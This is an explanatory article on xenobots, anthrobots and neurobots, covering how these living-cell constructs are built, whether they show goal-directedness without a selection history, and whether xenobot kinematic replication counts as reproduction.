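# Xenobots, anthrobots and goals in organisms without a selection history

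## What are biobots, and what does it mean to lack a selection history?

A biobot is a self-moving construct of living cells. In many biobots, the cells grow on a gel or printed scaffold that gives the construct its shape, but xenobots and anthrobots consist of cells alone. Xenobot cells come from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, and anthrobot cells come from the airway of an adult human. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, has worked on both. His collaborators on the early xenobots were the biologist Douglas Blackiston, who built them by hand, and the computer scientists Sam Kriegman and Josh Bongard.

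To make the simplest xenobots, a researcher cuts a small patch of future skin out of a frog embryo and leaves it in a mild salt solution. The patch closes into a ball, grows beating hairs on its outside and starts to swim on about the third day. It survives for a week or so on the yolk inside its cells. No frog has this body at any stage of its life, and as far as anyone knows, no ancestor of the frog had it either. Biologists usually explain why a living thing does something useful by pointing to ancestors that did the same and left more offspring as a result. A xenobot has no such ancestors, so selection among earlier xenobots can't explain what it does as a ball.

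### Frog skin without the frog

Biologists call the patch the animal cap. In an intact embryo it becomes skin and some nervous tissue. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) note in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells freed* that laboratories have been cutting out animal caps for decades, largely to see how the cells respond to chemical signals. Without any such signal, a cap turns into ordinary tadpole skin. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks*, list four cell types in this skin: cells that carry many cilia, cells that secrete mucus, cells that regulate salts, and small cells that release serotonin, which probably makes the cilia beat faster.

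Cilia are hair-like projections on a cell's surface that move fluid by beating. They spread mucus evenly over frog skin and sweep dirt out of human airways, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cells Form Into 'Xenobots' on Their Own*. Early tadpoles also glide through the water on their cilia, at the same speed as an excised cap, as Kriegman points out in *Biological Robots* (2023), an essay by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues in which the four makers of xenobots each give their own view. The a swimming balls' use of cilia is therefore less different than the Quanta article suggests when it describes them as putting cilia to a different purpose.

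All of these constructs start from wild-type cells, meaning cells with unedited genomes. The term refers only to DNA, so the cells may still be altered in other ways. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2020) describes the first xenobots, which moved using heart muscle. To make them, the team injected embryos with messenger RNA that kept cilia from forming, which changed how the cells developed but not their genome.

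One genome can yield two bodies, and this is easier to understand by looking first at single cells. Nearly every cell in an animal carries the same DNA. Whether a cell becomes skin or nerve depends on which genes are active in it, and that depends heavily on signals from its neighbours. Animal cap cells become skin if they stay together, but they become nerve cells if they are separated for three hours or more. Fotowat and colleagues used this to make the nerve precursors for their neurobots, which are xenobots with a simple nervous system. As a control, they separated cells with the same DNA and put them back together within half an hour, too soon for the switch to happen.

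Whole bodies work in a similar way. In an embryo, the cap receives signals from the tissues around it, and its cells form a flat sheet of skin on a tadpole. The same cells form a ball when they are cut off from those signals. *There’s Plenty of Room Right Here* draws this as two paths from a single frog genome, one to a tadpole and one to a xenobot.

The difference also appears in gene activity. Pai and colleagues compared seven-day-old xenobots with embryos of the same age by measuring transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of their active genes. Of 28,009 transcripts, 1,962 were much more abundant in the xenobots and 5,053 were much less abundant. The team set aside the 5,053 because an embryo contains many tissues that a ball of skin lacks. They then removed genes already known to be active in embryonic skin from the 1,962 and matched the rest to human genes, which left 537. Their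 catalogue of skin genes came from younger embryos, so some of the 537 may be genes that normal skin switches on later. The saltier water in which xenobots grow is not the cause, because embryos grown in it differed from ordinary ones in only six of about 24,500 transcripts.

The makers of xenobots disagree about what to call them. In their papers they mostly use "reconfigurable organisms". Levin considers xenobots proto-organisms. Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot", does not consider the constructs organisms by any definition, and thinks an unmodified animal cap should keep its old name. The disagreement is partly over credit and publicity, but also over how much about the constructs is new, which affects what anyone can infer from them.

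### What selection explains

A thing has a selection history if past variants of it lasted or disappeared because of what they did. Natural selection is the usual example, and also the usual explanation of why living things seem built for a purpose. *Teleological Notions in Biology* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996, revised 2026) reports that notions of purpose are widely thought impossible to eliminate from fields as different as genetics, medicine and psychiatry.

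A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and everyone agrees that the pumping is its function. One standard explanation, which the handbook chapter *Function and Teleology* sets out, is that the pumping explains why hearts are there. Past animals whose hearts pumped better survived and bred more, and their offspring inherited the better hearts. The noise was a by-product that did nothing to keep hearts in existence. The chapter makes the same point with windscreen wipers, which are on the car because they clear water and the manufacturer wanted something that would. Philosophers dispute whether every function needs a past of this kind, but biology has no serious rival account of where apparent purpose normally comes from.

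Natural selection requires variants that differ in how well they do, and whatever made the difference has to pass to the next generation, usually many times over. A basal xenobot, the spherical kind that forms without any sculpting, meets almost none of these conditions. A person cuts it out with forceps, and it later uses up its yolk and falls apart, leaving nothing to inherit its traits. Some xenobots do copy themselves by sweeping loose cells into piles, but in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) got at most two rounds of copying from spheres, which is too few for selection to do much. Each generation was also smaller than the last.

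### Three meanings of "no selection history"

The claim that biobots lack a selection history can be about their cells, the body those cells form, or a shape someone designed for that body. The cells do have a selection history, but the body does not. Some of the designed shapes have one if selection inside a computer counts.

The cells and their genome have as long an evolutionary history as any other living thing. Selection acting on frogs and their ancestors shaped the cilia, the proteins that make cells stick to one another, and the way damaged skin draws itself together, which also rounds an excised cap into a ball. *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, the 2021 paper that introduced the self-forming swimmers, attributes their cilia to "normal tissue patterning". Anthrobots also inherit their parts. Airway cells in a gel form hollow balls with the cilia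 on the inside. Gumuskaya, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, got the cilia to the outside by dissolving the gel and moving the balls to a thinner medium. In *Biological Robots*, Levin grants that once an ability has come to light, genetically specified parts and the laws of physics will explain it, but he claims that nobody could have predicted it from the genome.

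The multicellular body has no such past. As Levin writes in the same essay, "There has never been selection to form a functional xenobot". Lacking a selection history in this sense makes biobots interesting, and the claim seems secure, but it also holds for every scrap of tissue that anyone has ever kept alive in a dish. Blackiston agrees that the simplest xenobots are plain animal caps and that their swimming has been in the literature for decades. Gumuskaya and colleagues cite three other protocols that turn human airway cells into balls with outward-facing cilia, which their developers treat as organoids, miniature tissues for studying the lung. Small ciliated swimmers are not new in the history of life either. Fotowat and colleagues mention fossil larvae with swimming bands of cilia, though this particular body, built of this tissue by this genome, has no precedent.

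Some of a xenobot's abilities have a selection history even though xenobots themselves do not. A xenobot that someone cuts nearly in half will close the wound. No earlier xenobot survived because it did this, but selection favoured frogs whose skin healed, and the ability came with the frog tissue. Copying by sweeping up loose cells looks different. Kriegman and colleagues know of no plant or animal that reproduces this way, so selection explains the beating cilia and the stickiness of the cells, but not the copying itself. Healing therefore has a fairly ordinary evolutionary explanation that copying lacks, a difference we miss if we say only that "the xenobot" was never selected.

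The shapes of the muscle-driven xenobots of 2020 came from an evolutionary algorithm, a computer search that repeatedly varies designs, scores them and keeps the best. Kriegman and colleagues ran it 100 times from random starting designs, scoring each design by how far it travelled in ten simulated seconds. They filtered the winners for robustness and ease of building, then shaped frog tissue to match. A similar search in 2021 scored body shapes by how many generations of copies they made, and produced a C shape. The shapes of these xenobots can be explained much as the heart's can, because other shapes did worse and the search discarded them. But the competing variants were descriptions in a computer. The frog cells inherited nothing from them, and people had to shape the tissue by hand, which makes the case closer to that of the windscreen wiper. No search chose the form of basal xenobots,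 anthrobots or neurobots, so even this kind of explanation is unavailable for them.

### What counts as goal-directed

Deciding whether a biobot has goals also requires a definition of goal-directedness that does not assume the answer. A workable one is that a system is goal-directed if it reaches or keeps an end state from different starting points and despite disturbances, by correcting its course. The elements of this definition are common in the literature. *What does it mean to be an agent?* describes goal-directed processes as tending towards stable end states and compensating when something pushes them away. *Mind Everywhere* lists persistence in the face of difficulty and the ability to start from different places, along with other marks such as learning. To show that an organism can have several routes to one goal, it gives the example of an animal keeping its body temperature down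 by sweating, panting, slowing its metabolism or sitting in the shade.

The clause about correction is the most important part of the definition. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* contrasts goal-directed systems with a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows. A marble in a bowl is harder to classify, because it comes to rest at the bottom from any starting point and returns there after a push. But nothing in the marble changes in response to being in the wrong place; the same force acts on it throughout. An overheated animal, by contrast, starts doing something new because it is too hot. The line between the two will not always be sharp, and the healing of a cut xenobot falls close to it. Kriegman thinks the healing fits a model of sticky particles that adhere blindly, which would make it like the marble.

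The definition deliberately leaves out selection history, which is separate from the ability to correct course. A moth's camouflage, for example, has a selection history but doesn't correct anything. Experiments can then test whether something can correct its course without ancestors that were selected for doing so. A definition based on evolved purpose would have ruled out that possibility from the start.

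Watching xenobots move is not enough to settle whether they have goals. In 2021 Quanta Magazine reported xenobots circling particles and patrolling back and forth as if on the lookout, and Levin said that biologists who saw the films took them for animals from a pond. Two years later, Kriegman replied that a simulated bundle of motors with no senses will do the same things. It settles into one pattern of movement until something tips it into a new orientation, and then it abruptly turns round or keeps revisiting an object. He knew of no mechanism in xenobots that linked sensing to movement of the whole body, and Blackiston compared their cilia and muscle to windup toys. Since then, Pai and colleagues have found that basal xenobots change how they move when exposed to sound vibrations, while embryos of the same age do not. This is evidence that xenobots respond to a stimulus, but not that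 they have a goal. To show a goal, an experimenter would have to name the end state in advance, push the xenobot away from it in several different ways, and find that it changes its behaviour to get back.

### The constructs in order

| Published | Construct | Source of movement | Did selection of any kind produce the shape? | Introduced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Muscle-driven xenobots | Frog heart muscle | Yes, in simulation | Kriegman and colleagues |
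| March 2021 | Cilia-driven xenobots | Cilia on frog skin | Not for the self-forming spheres | *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* |
| November 2021 | Replicating xenobots | Cilia on frog skin | Not for the spheres; in simulation for the C-shape | Kriegman and colleagues |
| November 2023 | Anthrobots | Cilia on human airway cells | No | Gumuskaya and colleagues |
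| February 2026 | Neurobots | Cilia on frog skin, with nerve cells inside | No | Fotowat and colleagues |

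## How are xenobots made, and what do they do?

Researchers build xenobots in two ways. In the 2020 method, they put a piece of frog embryo tissue that would have become heart between two pieces that would have become skin, then carve the result into shape. The beating heart muscle makes the bot shuffle along the bottom of a dish. The 2021 method uses only the future skin, which closes into a ball, grows cilia and swims. Nearly all the experiments on both kinds come from Levin's laboratory at Tufts, Bongard's at the University of Vermont, and people who have worked with them. Some of the best-known results come from experiments on ten bots or fewer. The swimming is well established because other laboratories saw it in animal caps long before, but the evidence that xenobots gather particles and record exposure to light comes mostly from these researchers.

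### Building with heart muscle

A muscle-driven xenobot needs tissue from embryos of two different ages, because the animal cap is ready to cut well before any heart tissue forms. Kriegman and colleagues injected two batches of four-cell embryos with messenger RNA. One batch received the RNA that suppresses cilia, so that any later movement would have to come from muscle. The other received RNA for a red fluorescent protein, to show where the heart tissue ended up. The team kept the first batch at 14 °C and the second at 22 °C. Frog embryos develop faster in the warm, so a day later the cool embryos still had animal caps while the warm ones already had tissue that would become heart.

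A researcher used forceps to cut out the caps and the heart patch and lay the patch between two caps, then let the three layers heal together for an hour. The heart cells then matured into muscle that beats on its own. The researcher trimmed the bot to its final shape with forceps and a cautery electrode, a hot wire 13 micrometres thick.

For shapes without muscle, the team started from loose cells. They soaked animal caps for five minutes in a solution without calcium or magnesium, which frog cells need to stick together. They threw away the outer layer, shook the rest apart and pooled the cells from five caps. A day later the cells had gathered into a ball, and a day after that the ball was ready to carve. Carving could take up to three hours. It reduced a ball of 10,000 cells to about 5,000, according to *Engineered Multicellular Organisms* (2023), a patent application that reprints the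 2020 paper along with its supplementary figures.

Living tissue keeps only some of the shapes cut into it. Notches narrower than about 100 micrometres, or 12% of the body's length, closed as the tissue contracted, but wider ones lasted at least five days.

The finished bot sinks and rests on its underside, and its heart muscle moves it by pushing against the dish. The muscle cells beat in step, although the simulation that produced the bot's shape had assumed random timing. Kriegman and colleagues built six bots to one design and filmed them in 27 ten-minute runs. The bots moved in the direction the simulation had predicted, and they travelled much less far when upside down. This movement doesn't require sensing, because the muscle contracts regardless of what lies ahead of the bot. The direction of travel depends on where the muscle sits and which parts of the body touch the dish.

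The same team designed a xenobot with a pouch for carrying objects, but it carried them only in simulation. They did build a frog-tissue body with a hole through the middle, but gave it no muscle.

### Letting the skin close by itself

In *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines*, Blackiston and five co-authors introduced a method that uses no heart tissue and, for the simplest bots, no carving. A researcher cuts out the cap while the embryo is still a hollow ball of cells. Fotowat and colleagues start their neurobots the same way, and they report that the cap curls into a bowl and closes into a sphere within about half an hour. It has healed fully by the second day and begins to swim on the third. Pai and colleagues, who keep their xenobots at 14 °C, consider them mature at day seven, when the cells have finished specialising and the bots move most strongly.

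Frog cells suit this work because they need little care. Blackiston and colleagues note that xenobots survive in fresh water without food, whereas bots made from mammalian cells would need growth factors, nutrients and carefully controlled carbon dioxide levels. Fotowat and colleagues' unfed bots lived for 9 or 10 days on the yolk in their cells, and other batches have lasted up to 14 days. In a nutrient solution, the 2021 bots could survive for months. Xenobots have no mouth or gut, so keeping them in this solution is more like maintaining a tissue culture than feeding an animal.

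### Swimming

The cilia on each cell beat in waves and push water along the skin, which drives the ball the other way. A ball that pushes harder on one side will move in circles, so a curved path does not require steering. Fotowat and colleagues filmed 48 ordinary ciliated bots for half an hour each, as a comparison for their neurobots. Six did not move. The others tended to repeat a pattern, such as a circle of constant size or one that slowly grew or shrank.

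Xenobots vary in speed. In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language*, Le, Blackiston and colleagues (2026) re-tracked 155 xenobots in archived films of experiments in which each bot received a single pulse of electric current. Thirty-four of the bots were already still when the pulse came. One bot that swam steadily covered about one body length a minute. The median for the archive was about a quarter of that, partly because many bots were hardly moving.

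The bots also sped up and slowed down over tens of minutes even without a stimulus. Le and colleagues picked moments in the undisturbed part of the recordings, treated them as pulse times, and tested statistically for a change in behaviour. A well-calibrated test should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. One method gave false alarms in 21–23% of cases in each direction, and another in 27–62%. A slowdown after an exposure is therefore weak evidence that the exposure affected the xenobot, unless other bots went through the same procedure without the exposure.

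Moving bots were more likely to stop after longer real pulses. Of those that were moving when the current came on, none of the 22 that received 30 seconds or less stopped within the next ten minutes, while 17 of the 19 that received more than 220 seconds did. Pulse length had no detectable effect on which way a bot turned or whether a still bot started moving. The archive contains no bots that went without a pulse, so Le and colleagues claim only that stopping is associated with longer pulses. Even if the current caused the stopping, it may simply have harmed the bots. Stopping after a pulse also doesn't show that a bot can notice it has gone off course and turn back.

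The 2021 xenobots also swam through narrow channels. They may not have been steering, even though this looks more purposeful than circling in an open dish. Walls limit the directions a bot can move, and a ball that keeps pushing forward will often slide along them to the other end. A fair test of steering would compare the bot's path with that of a simulated ball that has cilia but no senses, in a channel of the same shape.

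### Closing cuts

Xenobots of both kinds close their wounds. In the 2020 work, the team used forceps to tear week-old bots that had no cilia, and all of them closed the wound within ten minutes. Within about five minutes, the ciliated bots of 2021 closed most of a cut that went halfway through the body.

By the end of a week, the outside of a xenobot is mature skin, and when it tears, the tissue contracts and draws the edges together, as it would on a tadpole. This is the closest xenobots come to correcting a disturbance, because the tissue responds to the damage. It is less clear what end state the tissue is heading for. Kriegman and colleagues write that their bots maintain the configuration imposed on them, which would mean closing wounds but leaving carved notches alone. However, the young tissue closed narrow notches that the researchers had cut deliberately, and it rounded off sharp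 edges.

Mature bots closed much larger wounds than bots did while being carved. *Engineered Multicellular Organisms* attributes the difference partly to the age of the skin, since the cells of a freshly carved bot are still specialising. The other reason it gives is that a single quick tear removes no tissue, while carving removes it over a longer period and so keeps the gap from closing. Neither explanation requires the bot to store a record of its intended shape.

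Torn bots can also heal into each other. *Scale invariant robot behavior with fractals* (2021) describes researchers using this to join xenobots into larger structures. The outer surface of an intact bot does not stick to its neighbours, but bots torn with forceps can attach to one another as they heal. The bond is permanent unless cut. When the researchers removed the outer layer of skin during construction, the bots stuck together on contact and sometimes fused into one large ball. Healing therefore seems to join raw tissue to whatever raw tissue is next to it, even another bot's. If healing restored each bot to its own original form, it ought to keep the two apart.

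None of this makes the healing trivial. Most machines cannot do it at all, and the xenobots' makers did not have to design it.

### Gathering particles

When xenobots move around in a dish scattered with fine particles, the particles end up in piles. The 2020 team used particles of carmine, a red dye. In dishes without xenobots, the dye had not clumped after 24 hours. With xenobots, particles were moving within an hour and had clumped by the next day, so the xenobots cause the piles. The simplest explanation is that they bump into particles and push them along, but cilia can also carry particles in the currents they make.

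Simulated xenobots can gather debris without sensing it. Kriegman and colleagues placed five virtual xenobots in a 15-by-15 grid of debris. The computer search had scored these designs on how far they travelled, and their muscles contracted without any input from the surroundings, but they still gathered the debris. One travelled fairly straight and the other four went round in ellipses, colliding as they went. A pushed particle stays where the bot leaves it, so a pile starts when a bot leaves one particle against another.

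The collisions produced some behaviour that looked social. Two bots would bump into each other, stick together, circle for several turns and then separate, both in the dish and in the simulation. Bots that still had their cilia became entangled more often and frequently changed partners. Here too, moving parts and contact were enough to produce the behaviour in simulation.

Swarms of the ciliated bots of 2021 also gathered particles into piles, and Blackiston and his co-authors built a computer model to predict what the swarms would do. Replicating xenobots do the same with loose frog cells. Scattering a pile and watching the bots build another would not show that they are trying to make piles, because bots that never stop pushing would also build another. Better evidence would be a change in the bots' behavior as the pile grew or shrank, which the dye experiment did not test.

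### Recording light

Blackiston and his co-authors also engineered a simple memory into xenobots; it did not arise from the cells' new arrangement. They injected embryos with messenger RNA for a fluorescent protein that glows green until light of a particular wavelength turns it permanently red, and then made xenobots from those embryos. They let ten of the bots swim in a dish with one lit spot. Afterwards three glowed red, which meant they had passed through the light.

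The cells would not have kept this record without the added RNA. The colour change is a chemical reaction inside the protein and has no connection to the cilia, so a bot cannot use the record to seek or avoid the light later. Only a person with the right microscope can read it. It is a memory in the same sense as the record of X-ray exposure on a hospital worker's film badge.

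## How do xenobots replicate, and is it reproduction?

Xenobots make new xenobots by sweeping loose frog cells into piles, which grow cilia and start to swim. This is kinematic self-replication, which means copying by moving loose parts together instead of by growing and dividing. It worked in all eight trials of the 2021 experiments, but with a lot of help from the experimenters, and no line lasted beyond four generations. The new bots contain no cells from the old ones and do not inherit their shape. They are copies in an engineer's loose sense, but they lack the heredity that natural selection needs.

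### In the dish

In an interview with Grow by Ginkgo (2022), an online magazine, Levin recalled watching xenobots heap up inert particles. This observation led the team to replace the particles with frog cells.

Kriegman and colleagues separated animal caps from 30 embryos into single cells, pooled them, and spread about 60,000 over the bottom of a 60 mm dish. They put 12 adult xenobots in the middle and left them for 20 hours. They kept the dish still, and kept the lights off because heat from the lamp caused weak currents in the water. Currents alone might have gathered the cells, so the team also watched dishes with loose cells but no xenobots. No offspring formed in these at any cell density, which shows that the bots' movement was necessary.

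Where the bots pushed cells together, the cells stuck to one another and the pile tightened into a ball. A pile of at least 50 cells could grow cilia and swim about five days later. The parents had about 3,000 cells each, so the smallest swimming offspring had a sixtieth as many cells and roughly a quarter of the diameter. Bongard told Science Friday that the bots "act like bulldozers". The bots only push the loose cells together, and those cells make the skin and cilia themselves, as they would if a researcher had done the pushing.

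Between generations, a researcher collected the new balls with a pipette, measured them, returned the parents to their old dish and washed away leftover cells. The offspring then spent five or six days in clean solution with an antibiotic. To start the next round, the researcher placed the 12 largest in a new dish with a fresh supply of loose cells. Blackiston told Nautilus that replication in the wild would require "an impossible amount of frog stem cells" in the pond.

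Choosing the largest offspring probably made the runs last longer. Offspring became smaller and fewer with each generation, until they were too small to develop into swimmers. Levin told Grow by Ginkgo that the bots may run out of yolk, and that feeding them might let them build bigger piles. Lack of energy may well limit what one bot can do in a night, but it explains the decline across generations less well, because every generation was made of fresh embryo cells and began piling at about the same age as the first. Bongard said that adding more loose cells helped a little, with diminishing returns, and Kriegman and colleagues found that spheres' offspring were hardly larger when the density of loose cells tripled from 50 to 150 per square millimetre.

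### Spheres against C shapes

The team then tried C-shaped parents with one narrow mouth, a design produced by an evolutionary algorithm. To make one, a researcher flattened a young ball under a light weight for three hours, waited a day, and cut it into a C with forceps and a hot wire. Loose cells collect in the mouth as the bot moves.

| Parents | Loose cells per mm² | Generations of offspring |
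|---|---|---|
| Spheres, four trials | Between 25 and 150 | 1 in each trial |
| Spheres, one trial | 150 | 2 |
| C shapes, first trial | 61 | 2, then stopped because of fungus |
| C shapes, second trial | 61 | 3 |
| C shapes, third trial | 91 | 4 |

The C shapes averaged 3 generations, 2.5 times the spheres' average of 1.2. That is an increase of 150%, but Kriegman and colleagues write that the number "increased 250%", which would put the C shapes at 4.2 generations. Their 149% increase in the diameter of the offspring probably needs the same correction, which would make the diameter about 1.5 times as large.

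Eight trials are very few. The team's statistical test gave P = 0.019, meaning that if shape made no difference, a result this favourable to the C shapes would turn up about 2% of the time. That figure matches a standard approximation meant for larger samples, but with eight results we can count the cases directly. There are 56 ways to pick three results out of eight, and two of them do as well as the real C-shape trials, because either of the two 2s can go with the 3 and the 4. So the chance is 2 in 56, or about 0.036. This still favours the C shape, but less strongly.

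The fungus probably hid some of the C shape's advantage. If the infected bots had produced a third generation, every C-shape trial would have done better than every sphere trial, and the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 56. The team took extra precautions against fungus in the next two trials, so conditions differed slightly between trials.

The differing densities are unlikely to explain the C shape's lead. The best sphere trial had more loose cells than any C-shape trial, yet it only equalled the worst of them. Density is more of a problem for the comparison of offspring size. To allow for it, the team divided each offspring's diameter by the density of cells in its dish. But if density has little effect on offspring size, this correction makes offspring from crowded dishes look too small and those from sparse dishes too large. Running both shapes at the same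 density would avoid this problem.

C-shaped xenobots were present only in the first round. Their offspring were spheres, so spheres built every later generation. Kriegman and colleagues found that trials with larger first-generation offspring went on for more generations, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the C shape helps by making the first offspring larger, so that more generations can pass before the offspring are too small to swim.

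A head start may not be the full explanation. The hand-made spheres were full-sized but usually completed only one round of replication. The C shapes' spherical offspring continued for two more rounds in one of the two uninfected trials and three in the other. Those offspring may have been at least as large as the hand-made spheres, but with only two trials, chance could also explain much of the difference.

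### What passes from parent to offspring

In the Wyss Institute's *AI-designed Xenobots reveal entirely new form of biological self-replication*, Kriegman describes Pac-Man-shaped parents with descendants down to great-great-grandchildren. None of the descendants had the Pac-Man shape, and none got their cells from their parents. Blackiston singles out the origin of the cells as unusual in Science News' *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021). Reproducing organisms normally give their offspring some of their own material, such as an egg or a bud.

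A xenobot's offspring therefore doesn't inherit its genome from its parent. Each parent came from a single embryo, while the loose cells came from a pool of 30 embryos, so one offspring could contain cells from many embryos. If a parent carried a useful mutation, its offspring would not receive it. Parent and offspring both descend from frogs, but the offspring doesn't descend from the parent in the ordinary sense.

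In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann considered what a machine would need to copy itself. In his informal version, the machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and has a memory tape that holds its instructions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) lists four components: a constructor that builds any machine whose blueprint it receives, a copier that duplicates blueprints, a controller that switches between the two, and a blueprint of the other three. The machine uses this blueprint twice, first to build the new machine and then to make a copy that it puts inside.

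The second use makes heredity possible. If someone alters the blueprint, the next machine is different, and so are the machines it makes. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve and do useful jobs as well as copy themselves.

Xenobots gather loose cells much as von Neumann's self-replicating machine gathers spare parts, but Kriegman and colleagues find nothing in them that clearly corresponds to the machine's four components. The frog genome is not a clear match for the blueprint, because the parent neither reads it to build the offspring nor copies it into them. The genome is already inside every loose cell, and those cells do most of the building. It doesn't specify the parent's C shape either, which a person has to cut by hand.

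Xenobots can usefully be compared with a robot described in *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The robot, a "seal", was made of five identical modules that join by magnets. A human operator steered it to five loose modules, one after another. These folded into a second seal while still attached to the first, and a programmed movement then pulled the two apart. As with xenobots, the parent kept all its parts and the offspring consisted entirely of new ones, but the seal's offspring also had the same number of parts as its parent, connected in the same way, which xenobot offspring do not. The operator and the robot's software supplied the plan for the second seal. Zhang and colleagues report one success with the seal and one with a three-module design, and have not yet tested whether an offspring can make another robot. Xenobots need no steering and have replicated for more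 generations, but they copy themselves much less accurately.

Poor copies would not rule out natural selection. It needs variants that differ in fitness and offspring that resemble their parents, but the resemblance can be slight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* gives an example in which one individual of size 0.75 has three offspring that average 0.85, and another of size 1 has four that average 0.9. The parents differ by 0.25 and their offspring by only 0.05, so heritability is 0.2. The average size still rises slightly, from 0.875 to about 0.879, because the larger parent has more offspring.

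Xenobots vary, and the C-shape trials suggest that some shapes produce more generations than others. But shape was not heritable, because C-shaped and spherical parents both had spherical offspring. Size might carry over from parent to offspring in a crude mechanical way if bigger bots build bigger piles, as the 0.93 correlation hints. These experiments can't show whether it does, because 12 bots shared each dish and there is no record of which bot built which pile. Putting large and small spheres in separate dishes, with the same density of loose cells, would show whether size carries over and whether choosing the 12 largest each time affected the size of the next generation.

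### Reproduction, assembly or a side effect

Bongard and Levin, two of the makers of xenobots, discussed the choice of words in an interview with Grow by Ginkgo. Bongard said they had tried to avoid "reproduction" in their paper because "replication" was less controversial, and roboticists had used "replication" in this sense since von Neumann. Levin said that xenobots are not a true biological lineage, because "they don't have strong heredity", but that they definitely make copies of themselves. The University of Vermont, however, used "reproduce" in the headline of its announcement.

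The case for calling it replication is that the offspring swim and can gather loose cells into further offspring, so they do what their parents do even if they differ in size and sometimes in shape. Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?* reports an objection from John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica. He said that the offspring are not true copies, and that the team had only found a better way for moving clusters of cells to organise other cells into smaller clusters. He describes the experiment accurately, but he expects more exact copying than biologists usually do, since a newborn animal is also smaller than its parents and may look quite unlike them. However, most newborn animals grow up, whereas a small xenobot stays small.

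In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) defines reproduction roughly as the production of a new individual, mainly through the causal role of particular existing individuals of the same kind. Xenobot offspring are new individuals, and they are the same kind of thing as their parents if "kind" is understood broadly. The causal condition is harder to meet. The dishes without xenobots show that parents are necessary, but the parents only push loose cells together. The rest depends on the cells themselves and on the people who supply them.

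The philosopher James Griesemer sets a stricter test, under which offspring must consist partly of material from their parents. Xenobots fail it, but Godfrey-Smith thinks the test excludes too much, because retroviruses such as HIV fail it too. An infected cell makes the new virus particles out of its own materials, yet retroviruses plainly reproduce and evolve. However, a retrovirus does pass on its genetic sequence, including small changes to it. Even a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold, passes on its fold, and Godfrey-Smith still considers it a very doubtful case of reproduction. Unlike prions, xenobots produce a new body from loose parts, but apart from a possible effect of size, they pass on nothing of their own.

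"Assembly" is therefore the more exact word. The assembly also appears to be a side effect of swimming, which is how Kriegman and colleagues describe the earlier piling of particles. In their simulation, bots with randomly directed cilia and no senses could produce offspring, because loose cells stuck together when they touched. The real bots might be doing something more complicated, but the results can be explained without it.

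Levin regards this replication as intelligence. He told Grow by Ginkgo that frog skin, cut off from everything a frog uses to reproduce, "figures out a new way to replicate". It is surprising that ordinary frog skin can do this. But the bots didn't have to find the raw material or work out what to do with it, because the experimenters had surrounded them with cells that form swimming balls whenever enough of the cells touch. We can't tell from replication alone whether xenobots pile up cells as a goal.

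With heredity, piling up loose cells could acquire a function over time, as pumping did in hearts. This can't start in xenobots unless size turns out to carry over from parent to offspring, because a xenobot that piles well otherwise passes on nothing that would make its offspring pile well too.

It would also help if other groups repeated the experiment. *Dishing on biobots like xenobots & anthrobots vs. organoids*, a post on the stem-cell blog The Niche, asks whether separate laboratories have reproduced the xenobot results and notes that a search of the medical literature turns up few laboratories working on xenobots.

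### A forecast of useful work

Like von Neumann, Kriegman and colleagues hoped that machines could do useful work while replicating. They tested this only in simulation, by putting virtual C-shaped bots in a dish with loose cells and an unfinished electrical circuit. The circuit had two power sources, four lights and sticky, disconnected wires. As the bots moved, they sometimes knocked a wire into place and switched on a light. After a set time, the program removed the original bots, divided their offspring between two new dishes with new circuits, and repeated the process.

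After 50 rounds of dividing, the virtual bots had switched on 5,024 lights. The total grew roughly with the square of the number of rounds, which is slower than the "exponential utility" the team discusses as a possibility for such machines. A fixed number of robots that don't replicate would add lights at a constant rate, so the replicating bots would eventually overtake them.

The forecast assumes more supplies and a longer-lasting line of xenobots than the real experiments had. At four lights per dish, 5,024 lights require at least 1,256 dishes, each with a circuit and a regularly renewed stock of cells. Kriegman and colleagues acknowledge that the supply of cells would have to grow faster and faster, and point out that one female frog can lay thousands of eggs a day. The simulated line also lasted all 50 rounds, while the longest real one ended after four generations.

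## What do anthrobots do, and do they repair neurons?

The abilities of xenobots might have depended on something peculiar to frogs or to embryos, so Gumuskaya and colleagues looked for similar abilities in airway cells from adult humans. The anthrobots they made swim much like xenobots, along paths that depend largely on their body shape and the position of their cilia. In the group's best-known experiment, neurons grew across a scratch wherever a bridge of fused anthrobots stayed in place. This is fairly good evidence that the bridges help neurons grow, but there were only five bridges, all from one laboratory, and nobody knows how they work.

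### From airway cell to swimmer

The team grew commercially supplied airway cells in a flat layer, then spread single cells through Matrigel, a protein gel that resembles the material around cells in the body. Over 14 days the cells divided and formed hollow balls with their cilia on the inside, as in a windpipe.

An enzyme then dissolved the gel in about an hour. Gumuskaya told Scientific American that this is the tricky step, because the enzyme has to remove the gel's proteins but leave the ones that hold the balls together. The team moved the balls to a non-stick dish, and within a week many had cilia on the outside. Gumuskaya and colleagues think that the outer cells move inward once they have no gel to hold on to, and that the ciliated cells take their place.

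Of 2,281 balls, 1,127 started moving within three weeks. Most of the others had cilia too, so cilia alone are not enough for movement. A drug that stops cilia from beating sharply reduced movement, so they are still necessary. Anthrobots measure 30 to 500 micrometres across and swim at 5 to 50 micrometres per second, so a 100-micrometre anthrobot covers its own length in 2 to 20 seconds. Nobody has to cut or shape them, so they are much easier to produce in large numbers than xenobots.

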